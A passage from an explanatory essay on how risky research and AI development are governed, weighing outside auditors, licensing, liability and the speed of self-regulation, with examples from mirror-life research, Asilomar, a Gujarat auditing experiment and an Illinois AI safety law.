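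Funders can refuse grants and journals can refuse papers, but no specific law binds a scientist who disagrees. Researchers also disagree about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, could produce long-lasting drugs, but it would also bring scientists much closer to making a mirror bacterium. The authors did not want to stop all research on mirror molecules, and some chemists fear that broader limits would block useful medicine to guard against a distant danger.

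### When the expert gains from the risk

In all these cases, outsiders need advice from people who may benefit if the work continues. AI companies know the most about their own systems, as virologists do about their own experiments. Excluding them would leave the assessment to people who understand the subject less well.

Outside evaluators are the usual answer, but they often depend on the company for both access and income. In a field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund instead of letting each factory choose and pay its own, and rechecked some of the readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories reduced it, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Both the accord and the Illinois Act leave the choice of auditor to the developer.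 A government evaluator doesn't depend on the company for income but still needs time. A US executive order of June 2026 asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Funding conditions work when scientists depend on public grants. They have much less effect on the leading AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers.

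Licensing can cover everyone, because doing the work without a licence is illegal no matter who funds it. The regulator still has to know what to license, and often has to hire people from the industry to find out. Licences may also protect large companies from competitors who cannot afford the paperwork.

**Liability** gives a company a reason to act on what it knows about a risk, because it pays if it is wrong. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be sued after an accident, and accounts of the meeting often credit that warning with helping to produce an agreement. But a company can lose no more than it owns. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the figure the American government uses, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause $14.2 trillion of harm, which is more than any company could pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The Illinois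 Act does not give injured people a right to sue under it, so liability would have to come from other laws.

These weaknesses differ, so the remedies can support one another. For example, a licence could require insurance, which would give the insurer its own reason to demand an honest audit.

### The case for speed

Self-governance has one clear advantage over law, which is that it can take effect sooner. The White House accord gave companies about three months to hire an external auditor, while the Illinois Act gave them nearly eighteen months from its signing. Berg and his colleagues called for a pause in gene-splicing almost two years before the NIH issued its rules. Researchers argued against creating mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone expected to make them, when few legislators had heard of the idea.

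Scientists and companies can also correct their own bad rules quickly. If Congress had written the first recombinant DNA restrictions into law, it might have had to pass another law to remove them after the danger proved smaller than researchers had feared. Speed matters even more for AI, because a test that is useful today may be too easy for next year's systems.

The same flexibility lets a company abandon a rule when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic's pledge shows. A law can preserve some of the speed of company rules while making such changes harder to hide. Under the Illinois Act, a developer writes its own safety framework and may revise it, but must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).
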